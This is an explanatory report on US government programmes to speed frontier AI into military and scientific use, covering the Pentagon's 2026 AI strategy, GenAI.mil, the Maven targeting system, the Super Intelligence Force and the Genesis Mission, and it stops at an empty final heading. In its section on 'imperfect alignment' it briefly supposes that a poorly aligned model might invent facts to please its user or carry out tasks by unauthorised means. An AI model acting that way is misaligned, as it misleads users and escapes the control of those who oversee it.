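# National government programmes to accelerate frontier AI for military use

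## What these programmes are and why governments run them

National frontier AI programmes are government efforts to speed up the development of the most capable AI systems and their use by armed forces and intelligence services. Governments pursue them by buying access to commercial models, opening state laboratories, supercomputers and data, loosening contract rules and, in some cases, invoking emergency powers. The United States runs the largest and best documented programmes, and China also has a large effort. Smaller powers have begun to follow. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) of the London policy institute Chatham House lists the European Union, Israel, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Ukraine as places with lively industries in dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military applications.

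### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe it as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability, without thresholds for model size or computing power. The frontier therefore moves as the technology does, and a model that was at the frontier when officials signed the contract may be well behind it by the time soldiers can use it. Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a framework for Pentagon programme managers, points to one response, a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement" in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy. The requirement aims to field new models within 30 days of their public release.

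Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Analysts count it in chips, arithmetic operations or the electric power a data centre draws. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that training Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 4 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly twenty times its figure for OpenAI's older GPT-4.

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, using very large amounts of data. Running a model, or inference, means giving the finished model an input and getting a result. A frontier training run can occupy a very large cluster of chips for months. A single copy of the finished model needs far less hardware and can run on a closed military network if the owner of the weights hands them over or installs them there. A defence ministry can therefore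 use a frontier model without being able to build one.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work, though people disagree on the exact definition. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical usage as a future AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares several alternatives. Some are based on economically useful work, some compare AI with the best experts instead of typical practitioners, and one uses ten domains of ability from the psychology of human intelligence.

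The disagreement becomes a practical problem once a government makes AGI the goal of a programme. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) proposes such a programme and describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are two different goals, possibly years apart, and an official running the programme could not tell from the text which one to aim for.

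On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, where the law permits. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* points out that the technology itself did not change.

### Why governments start from behind

The state led the development of nuclear weapons and early computing. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, and the US government owned the plants that made the material for the atomic bomb. According to Bego, Silicon Valley also grew out of defence contracting, and Cold War military money backed semiconductors, GPS and the internet. By contrast, companies built frontier AI with private capital for a commercial market, and armed forces became customers only later.

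The change is clearest in the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) examines data on 500 AI supercomputers and finds that the public sector's share of their total performance fell from 60% in 2019 to 20% in 2025. The research group Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold. These figures might omit a secret military cluster, but one large enough to reverse the trend would be hard to hide. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had hardware worth $7 billion and used as much electricity as 250,000 households.

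Chip ownership is also concentrated. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked worldwide at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models. A government that wants frontier capability therefore has to deal with both the developers, which hold the weights and employ the specialists, and the cloud companies, which hold most of the chips.

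A government cannot easily outbid either group. Bego puts large US technology companies' 2025 spending on data centres and other infrastructure at over $300 billion. Berg and Ho estimate that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and that NASA took 0.8%, or about $244 billion, at the height of the Apollo programme. The comparison is rough because the companies' spending also covers ordinary cloud business, but a government that matched Apollo's peak spending could still be spending less than its own suppliers.

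Besides money, Bego names two other difficulties: opaque and burdensome procurement, and public distrust of companies that work with the military. But governments have things that no AI company can buy, namely classified data, weapons laboratories, test ranges, control over permits, and the power to make law. How useful these are depends on the role a government chooses.

### Customer, owner or director

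The simplest role for a government is as a customer. It pays for access to models that companies have already built for the general market, as the Pentagon did in July 2025 when it announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. This is the quickest route, because private investors have already paid for training. However, the government has to accept a model whose behaviour was shaped by its supplier, who may also want a say in how soldiers use it. The supplier takes risks too, and Bego cites the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic as an example.

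A government can also own computing infrastructure and data. The main US example is the Genesis Mission, in which the Energy Department combines federal supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one AI platform. As the owner, a government decides who can use these resources and on what terms, and it can offer researchers material that exists nowhere else. Owning them does not give it a frontier model, and it still buys its chips from private industry.

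The most ambitious role a government can take is directing a single national project. Berg and Ho write that people usually imagine such a project as having three features: the US government starts it, private AI resources such as compute are combined under it, and investment in compute reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. The clearest official call for one came in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. But the commission proposed to do this through multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, which would make the government a very large customer as well as the project's director.

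Most programmes today combine the roles of customer and owner, because companies have the models and most of the chips, while governments have restricted data, laboratories and a guaranteed use for the product. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, is tasked with coordinating federal agencies. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not function as an AI research laboratory.

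### The motives governments give

Military advantage is the most direct of the stated motives. The 2026 strategy memorandum of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, starts from the premise that AI will redefine military affairs. Its stated aim, as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, is to build on an existing US lead and make fighters "more lethal and efficient". According to Bego, the success of cheap drones and of commercial systems such as the Starlink satellite network in Ukraine also persuaded many planners outside the United States that military strength now depends on the civilian technology industry as well as on arms manufacturers. The war is good evidence for the military value of drones and satellite links but weaker evidence for that of large language models, and Bego's analysis does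 not cover the actual battlefield value of AI.

Fear of a rival's lead comes up even more often in the political argument. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). He argues that falling behind increases dangers from adversaries, including dangers that nobody has yet identified, and that the leading country is better placed to deal with them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers should coordinate a slowdown because new models need more time for proper evaluation. Clayton rejected this view, saying that no American should think it a good strategy (Riley, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, 2026).

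Much depends on how close China is, and US bodies have published evidence pointing both ways. The commission that called for a Manhattan Project reported in November 2026 that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that Chinese chipmakers still lagged. The gap in computing power remained significant, mainly because of US export restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. In the same month, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described Chinese models as performing near the frontier, but attributed much of their apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If both accounts are right, China is following closely with inferior hardware, which is at least as strong a reason to guard chips and model outputs as it is to race faster.

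The remaining motive is concern about dependence on suppliers, though governments worry about different ones. The House Homeland Security Committee worries about Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because American businesses already use them widely for their low price and adaptability. In its report, the committee compares them to equipment from the Chinese telecoms manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The committee's first recommendation is to build an American alternative to the Chinese models. Many other governments worry about depending on the United States, so interest is growing in sovereign AI, meaning models, chips or data centres under a state's own control. The Pentagon depends on a handful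 of domestic companies.

Commercial interests accompany these official reasons. Bego observes that frontier developers have sought defence contracts and present their work as serving national goals. She adds that investors have begun to doubt the returns on AI spending, and that strategic rivalry could pressure governments to keep the market from collapsing. Officials who argue for speed on security grounds may be sincere and still help companies find customers.

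### Timeline and legal instruments

- **March 2021:** The US National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress created, urges the government to make its defence and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025.
- **November 2024:** The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommends a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI.
- **January 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which makes American dominance in AI federal policy.
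- **July 2025:** The Pentagon announces its agreements with four frontier AI companies.
- **November 2025:** Trump orders the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, with new rules on military AI.
- **January 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issues the Pentagon's AI strategy.
- **October 2026:** Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.

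The act of December 2025 is the only entry that Congress passed into law. The others are advice, contracts or instructions within the executive branch. What officials can do with each entry depends on its legal status.

Hegseth issued his strategy, a statement of goals and priorities, on 9 January 2026 as one of three coordinated memoranda. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises the memoranda for contractors. The strategy binds commanders and officials because Hegseth is their superior. It gives them no new legal power or money, and a later secretary can withdraw it.

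An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It has legal force only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president the relevant power, and a successor can cancel it. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office and signed Order 14179 three days later. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to write an existing order on technology supply chains into statute so that challenges to the order's status would not delay enforcement.

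An authorisation is a law in which Congress creates or continues a programme, sets its rules and often specifies how much money it may receive. Congress passes one for the Pentagon each year, the National Defense Authorization Act. Courtney compares the act for 2026 with Hegseth's memorandum. Hegseth demands wartime speed from programme managers, but the act sets binding requirements for them and overrides the memorandum where the two conflict.

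To spend the sum named in an authorisation, an agency also needs an appropriation, a law that lets it spend a stated amount for a stated purpose. The Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without one, and executive orders routinely contain a clause making them "subject to the availability of appropriations". Congress normally appropriates money through yearly bills, but it can also use reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

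The 2024 proposal for an AGI programme shows why a large project needs both kinds of law. The commission asked Congress for broad authority to sign multiyear contracts and, separately, for funding. Officials would need the funding to pay contractors, and without the authority they might have to rely on contracts too short for a company to finance a data centre on.

Smaller initiatives can start sooner because agencies may use existing powers and money that Congress has already provided for a broad enough purpose. The Super Intelligence Force is working partly within such limits. Its first report is due within 120 days, and Riley reports that it will recommend how agencies can respond better to security breaches under their existing powers. A president can launch a programme within weeks but cannot expand it beyond the money Congress has provided.

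## How the Pentagon's acceleration strategy is organised and what it has fielded

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 mostly sets out which projects take priority, who is responsible for them and which internal rules are set aside. It brought no new money or legal powers. By the autumn the Pentagon was making very wide use of the GenAI.mil portal, mainly for office work, and the Maven Smart System, for intelligence and targeting. Both systems predate the strategy, so it can account for only part of their growth.

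### From the secretary to the project leaders

An order under the strategy passes through five levels. Hegseth, the secretary, issues it. His deputy, Steve Feinberg, settles disputes that officials below him cannot resolve. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, supervises the Pentagon's AI office, which Cameron Stanley has led since January 2026. The office was renamed in November from the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). The project leaders are at the lowest level, and each works with a sponsoring organisation inside the Pentagon.

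When the AI office reached full operations in June 2022, it reported directly to the deputy secretary, according to *Pentagon’s AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled* (Demarest, 2022). The Pentagon moved it under Michael in August 2025. A defence official quoted in MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* promised that the move would add no layers of review, though it put one more official between the office and the deputy secretary. Hegseth's memorandum partly offsets this by requiring project leaders to demonstrate progress every month to both Feinberg and Michael.

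The order on data shows how the chain works. Under the Department of War memorandum, Stanley's office may direct the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Suppose the AI office asks an Air Force command for drone footage that a project leader needs. If the command refuses, it has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who either resolves the matter or passes it up to Feinberg. The burden of justification therefore falls on the command rather than the project leader. But Hegseth set no deadline for handing over the data, so a command with a plausible security objection could withhold it for longer than seven days.

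Drones have a separate reporting chain. The leaders of Project Agincourt, which is setting up a new command for autonomous warfare, report directly to Hegseth, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The seven Pace-Setting Projects

Hegseth chose seven "Pace-Setting Projects" meant to set the speed for the rest of the Pentagon. Several involve AI agents, programs in which a model uses other software to carry out a series of steps by itself. The Pentagon uses "enterprise" to mean administration.

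| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Agents help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster simulation, with lessons flowing between simulators, developers and operations |
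| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure" in place of static postures |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Three million military and civilian staff get access to leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A tested method for building agents that handle administrative work |

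Each of the seven projects has measurable goals and a single accountable leader, who is allowed to fail if the failure speeds up learning. The future users of each system had to give a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July 2026. Every military department, combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a specialised field) and defence agency also had 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to follow soon after. The AI office ranks these by speed and impact. A classified annex lists further initiatives.

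Much of this work was already going on. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy*, an analysis for defence contractors, cites an Air Force test of a battle management system and military research on moving autonomous systems from simulation into the real world. It also cites the news site Defense One, which counts this as the Pentagon's third AI strategy in as little as four years. The projects are new, but some may repeat what other offices are doing.

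Two of the warfighting projects held public events shortly before the July deadline. Swarm Forge scheduled a trial of autonomous systems, called Crucible 2, for 22 to 26 June at Camp Blanding in Florida. The AI office chose 25 companies from a record 133 submissions, including Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir, according to *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026). Some were due to demonstrate their systems and others only to watch, but all 25 were to receive contracts for further work, so a Swarm Forge contract is not evidence that a company's systems performed well in the trial.

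The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander within seconds, according to *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026). The combatant commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. The first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Stanley called it "warfighting AI at operational scale" and said that human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. In the same announcement, however, officials described rigorous testing and operational evaluation as still to come, and they gave no results.

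Both announcements give dates, partners and purposes, but neither gives error rates or compares the systems with human staff officers. Hegseth ordered monthly demonstrations for Feinberg and Michael but did not order anyone to publish the results, so people outside the Pentagon depend on what officials choose to announce.

### Rules meant to create speed

Hegseth's most specific rule requires the Pentagon to field new models within 30 days of their release. The AI office must arrange deliveries with suppliers to meet that deadline, and a supplier's ability to meet it becomes a primary criterion for future purchases. Forecast International compares the rule with GPT-4, which Microsoft took 18 months to make available on its cloud for top secret work.

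Suppliers cause only part of the delay, and a purchasing criterion that makes them deliver faster does not shorten security approval. Before software can run on a military network, an official has to grant an authority to operate, a formal finding that its security risks are acceptable. Stanley told a conference in September that these approvals can take up to 18 months and that the Pentagon was reviewing them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. His office is also testing agents that write some of the compliance documents, Edwards (2026) reported in July in *Cameron Stanley*.

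OpenAI's ChatGPT took more than six months to join GenAI.mil, which shows how slow a new supplier's first connection can be. On 9 February the Pentagon announced a partnership to add ChatGPT, and by June OpenAI was planning a July start. xAI's Grok may also have been late. Hegseth said in January that it would go live on the portal "later this month" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*), but the Pentagon announced only in August that both had joined (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). However, MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* already counted Grok as part of the portal in February. These delays do not strictly break the 30-day rule, which concerns new versions and leaves room for a slow first connection. A fairer test would be how quickly the portal received new versions of Google's Gemini, which had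 been available there from the start.

Hegseth also told Michael to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly. It may waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that the Pentagon made for itself, and escalate other obstacles for a quick decision. It cannot waive an act of Congress, but its power is still broad because the Pentagon regulates much of its own conduct through internal directives, including many of its rules on autonomous weapons. Hegseth's list of blockers covers data sharing, security approvals, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". Under that wording, the Board could waive some of the checks that would show whether a system works.

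Funding is meant to follow the same priorities. The AI office measures how fast each project deploys its system, how many people use it and how it affects missions. The Pentagon is supposed to use the usage and impact figures to decide which systems get resources and which to drop. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Because users are easier to count than effects on missions, an official who wants to protect a budget has an incentive to increase the number of users.

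### The case for and against "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth justifies this approach on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He does not define alignment, a term AI researchers use for how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. A poorly aligned model might make up facts to satisfy its user, or carry out a task by means that nobody authorised. Because the memorandum is about bureaucratic delay, Hegseth might also have meant agreement between offices. On the more worrying technical reading, he has ranked the two risks before anyone has tested a particular system for a particular job.

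There are good reasons for speed. Hegseth argues that frontier models are becoming smarter and more robust. If he is right, a soldier with a two-year-old model has a weaker and less reliable tool. Trials with real users can also help by revealing faults that a laboratory would miss, provided that developers correct them within days, as he demands. Finally, American caution will not make American troops safer if an adversary fields comparable systems first. Stanley has answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

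Hegseth applies the same ranking to uses with very different risks. A false statement in a draft memo causes little harm if someone reads the draft, but a false identification in a list of targets can kill people, which no later software update can undo. Quick deployment also exposes all users to the same fault at once. Learning from failures requires someone to record them, but the measures that Hegseth prescribes by name are deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact. He does order benchmarks for "model objectivity", but these accompany his objection to ideological tuning, and Forecast International doubts that any generative model can precisely meet a standard of objective truth.

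The competitive argument shows that delay does harm, but not that another month of testing would do more harm than a fault in a targeting system. That depends on how often the system fails, which only tests can measure. Hegseth's ranking is reasonable for reversible office work that a person checks, but he has not justified it for targeting.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, an AI portal, is the project most Pentagon staff will have noticed. When the second Trump administration began, about 80,000 people in the Pentagon were using generative AI, according to James Mazol, Michael's deputy. They used what he called "homebrew" models from the Air Force's research laboratory and elsewhere. Hegseth opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a government version of Gemini, and the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force have all since adopted it as their preferred AI system.

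The Pentagon counted over a million users of the portal by 9 February 2026. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reported that Michael put the number at 1.5 million in May, and Stanley gave 1.7 million at the start of the summer. On 22 September, Mazol also gave 1.7 million, out of a workforce of three million, and estimated that about half a million people used generative AI nearly every day. Two days later, Graham reported an official's claim of more than 2 million users in a single week. That claim conflicts with Mazol's total, because the number of people who used the portal in one week cannot exceed the number who had ever used it. Mazol may have repeated a figure that was almost three months old, or the two officials may have counted different things, such as people and accounts.

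All of these numbers come from Pentagon officials, and the press reports cite no independent count. Mazol's figure of half a million is the best measure of real adoption among them, because it excludes people who logged in only once. It is about one employee in six, which is still a lot for a portal less than a year old.

People use the portal mostly for routine work. Early users praised it for writing memos, making slides and drafting recommendations for awards, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Officials have also boasted of using it to produce reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Staff have made over 100,000 agents with it. Other early users told reporters that it offered little beyond an ordinary commercial chatbot, and one defence official called it "a collection of stovepiped commercial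 products that you lock yourself into". Those users also worried about invented facts, leaks of sensitive data and the stored Google search results that Gemini draws on by default.

None of this shows whether the portal saves time or improves the work. Stanley warned on 22 September that the Pentagon lacked the computing power to put AI into everything and would have to choose smaller models where they were good enough. That is in tension with Hegseth's demand for the latest model everywhere. Mazol nevertheless said that frontier models would spread to the secret and top secret networks and to special access programmes, the Pentagon's most restricted projects.

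### The Maven Smart System

Maven, which is not one of the seven projects, has a much more direct part in combat. It began in 2017 as a programme for labelling objects in drone images. The data-analysis company Palantir developed the present system, which combines material from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports with records of troops and supplies. Its software picks out possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stores. Users can then compare ways of responding and follow the outcome in the same program. Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

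Mazol said in a speech that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, and he connected the rise with Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran (Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley told a cybersecurity summit in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, and he named logistics, force readiness and budgeting as new uses (Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The war drew attention to gaps in these areas because commanders needed a better view of their munitions stocks. Stanley admitted that the Pentagon was good at tactical uses of AI but not yet at connecting its supply chains.

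The Marine Corps is one example of how access to Maven has widened. Until October 2026, its licence covered only certain commands on the secret network. Since 1 October, all its commands, including the reserves, can get accounts on any network their staff may use, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). About 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August summit on Maven, and the service has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. The new licence covers unclassified, secret and top secret versions, according to an unnamed source cited in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

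Officials say that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours, about 500 a day. Stanley gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, roughly 340 a day, and called the result "magic on the battlefield". These are again the Pentagon's own figures. They count targets but do not show how many the software wrongly identified, how long a person spent checking each one, or how many strikes the same staff could have planned without Maven. An independent assessment would have to compare Maven's suggestions with what was really at each location. United Nations expert panels have warned that AI targeting without human intervention carries legal and ethical risks because the software can pick up biases from its training data.

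Maven's record is also limited evidence about frontier AI. Recognising vehicles in drone images is a task for specialised software that long predates today's general-purpose models. Maven has used at least one such model, Anthropic's Claude, according to earlier Reuters reporting, but the published figures do not separate Claude's contribution from that of the rest of the system. The Iran campaign therefore does not show whether the military needs the newest models within 30 days.

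On 9 March 2026 Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September, a status that gives a programme a permanent place in military planning and budgets. He expected the change to bring stable, long-term funding and make Maven easier to adopt. He also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, to the AI office, and gave the Army responsibility for future contracts with Palantir. The order will probably last longer than most of Hegseth's strategy, because a later secretary who wanted to stop using Maven would have to dismantle an established programme with over 100,000 users.

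### Coordination from the White House

In the autumn, the White House began to build its own structure above the agencies. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies on 29 September 2026, the day he changed the official terminology. According to NDTV Profit, the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and they agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), described it as an agreement under which the companies would effectively police themselves. The signatories include the developers of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, so outside auditors could in principle produce independent evidence about models that the Pentagon already uses, though it is unclear whether the Pentagon or the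 public would see it.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and presented it as the next step after the accord. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reproduces his post. Jay Clayton chairs the group. The White House has not published full details, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the members from a reported charter. The vice chairs are Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (the competition and consumer regulator), and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

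The 120-day report is due about 1 February 2027. Its subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, the dangers of too much regulation, and risks to banks, energy, transport, farming and water. The members are also supposed to consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The agenda is largely civilian, and the reported charter does not put the Force in charge of the Pentagon's projects. But Michael, who supervises the AI office and set up the Board that can waive the Pentagon's internal rules, will also help to recommend standards for the whole government.

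Some Democrats doubt that the Force will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would lead to concrete protections or serve as public relations. Trahan's point is hard to answer, because a task force can recommend a duty to report breaches, but only Congress can impose a general one.

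### The Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon renamed its AI office, the CDAO, the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026. Stanley said that the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". The office's programmes, open tenders and partnerships continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Marine Corps guidance on the new vocabulary, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), states that the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use are also unchanged.

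The office now publicly names fewer of its leaders. In 2022 the Pentagon named its chief, his deputy and eight others, including a chief of AI assurance, the field concerned with whether systems are safe and reliable. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that by late November 2026 the leadership page listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople gave her no updated organisation chart and would not confirm who was running Maven. DefenseScoop had reported in August that Colonel Molly Solsbury had been appointed Maven's director, but an unnamed source told Vincent that Solsbury no longer held the post and that several other senior jobs were empty.

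The Pentagon had published such names for years, and Hegseth's strategy relies on "single accountable leaders". A reorganisation may explain some of the silence, and the Pentagon can have security reasons for withholding names. But Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". Feinberg and Michael presumably know whom to call when the system fails, but members of Congress, companies and soldiers cannot find that person's name on the office's website.

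## How the Energy Department's Genesis Mission works

The Pentagon's strategy mostly speeds up the use of models that companies have already built, while the Genesis Mission uses resources the government owns. The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, with powerful supercomputers and decades of scientific data. On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which directs the department to combine these resources into one AI platform for research. The order concerns AI for science. It does not require anyone to build AGI, and it does not itself provide funding.

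The official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, puts the country's research spending at $1 trillion a year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Progress towards the goal will be hard to judge, because researchers can publish more papers or file more patents without learning more. In October 2026 the department launched an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, as part of the effort (the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026)).

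### Who leads it

Trump made the energy secretary, Chris Wright, responsible for carrying out the order. Wright controls the laboratories and computers, and Gil, his under secretary for science, runs the mission day to day. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies through an interagency council. He has to persuade these agencies, because they have their own budgets and priorities.

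In their legal analysis *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) note that Trump gave specific tasks only to the Energy Department. They expected cooperation between agencies to depend largely on Congress adding or redirecting money. Nevertheless, more than 15 agencies had promised contributions by July 2026. Participating agencies must use the shared platform for research on the mission's chosen problems, as far as their budgets and legal duties allow.

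### What the Platform joins together

The order requires the shared system, called the American Science and Security Platform, to combine laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud services with federal, company and openly available datasets. The Platform runs scientific foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data from one field, such as chemistry. Researchers can adapt these models to particular problems. AI agents are supposed to explore possible designs, evaluate results and automate the steps in between. The Platform also includes robotic laboratories and production equipment that can act on the models' outputs.

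A large part of this is the American Science Cloud, a federated system in which the laboratories keep their own machines and connect them through common services. Slides that the Department of Energy (2026) prepared in March show its layers. Laboratory computing centres and commercial clouds supply the hardware. Above them, shared services catalogue and move data, adapt models, and run training and simulations. An agent framework coordinates the work, and a separate security layer checks users' identities, controls their access and allocates resources.

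For a university chemist, one login should replace a series of separate applications. The department announced this single sign-on in July, and FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, reported that both companies and laboratories could use it. GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research* reports that Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, presented the cloud as an alternative to researchers building their own AI systems.

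### From dataset to experiment and back

In the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery*, officials described the Platform as "closed-loop", because experimental results feed back into the models that proposed the experiments. Suppose a team wants a metal alloy that stays strong inside a hot reactor:

1. The team collects old measurements and simulation results from several laboratories, puts them into one format and records where each came from.
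2. A supercomputer trains a model on these data to predict an alloy's strength from its ingredients and heat treatment.
3. An agent uses the model to sort through many thousands of recipes, runs detailed simulations of the best few hundred and plans an experiment on perhaps twenty.
4. A robotic laboratory melts the samples, heats and stretches them, and records when they break.
5. The team adds all the results, including the failures, to the dataset and retrains the model before choosing the next twenty.

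Most of the time saved comes from the third step. The laboratories already simulate materials and machines very well, but detailed simulations are slow. Gil wants to train models on the output of these simulations so they can predict the results much faster. A model trained this way also learns the simulation's mistakes, which is why the physical test matters.

Gil said in a February talk that research could become a hundred times faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). If a fraction *p* of a project's time goes on steps that AI cannot shorten, the project can become at most 1/*p* times faster. If half the time is spent at the furnace and the testing machine, doing everything else instantly would only double the speed. For a hundredfold gain, the steps that AI cannot shorten could take no more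 than 1% of the original time. This might happen in a field that works almost entirely by computation, but it is much less likely for reactor materials, which have to survive long physical tests.

Data preparation is another slow step. In November Gil acknowledged that getting existing datasets ready for AI would still take a huge effort (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Some projects concentrate on one part of the loop. The University of California San Diego is enlarging a database of RNA structures fivefold so that developers can train better models on it. At the other end of the loop, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads a project on a shared system for designing particle accelerators and running them autonomously.

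### What the department delivered by each deadline

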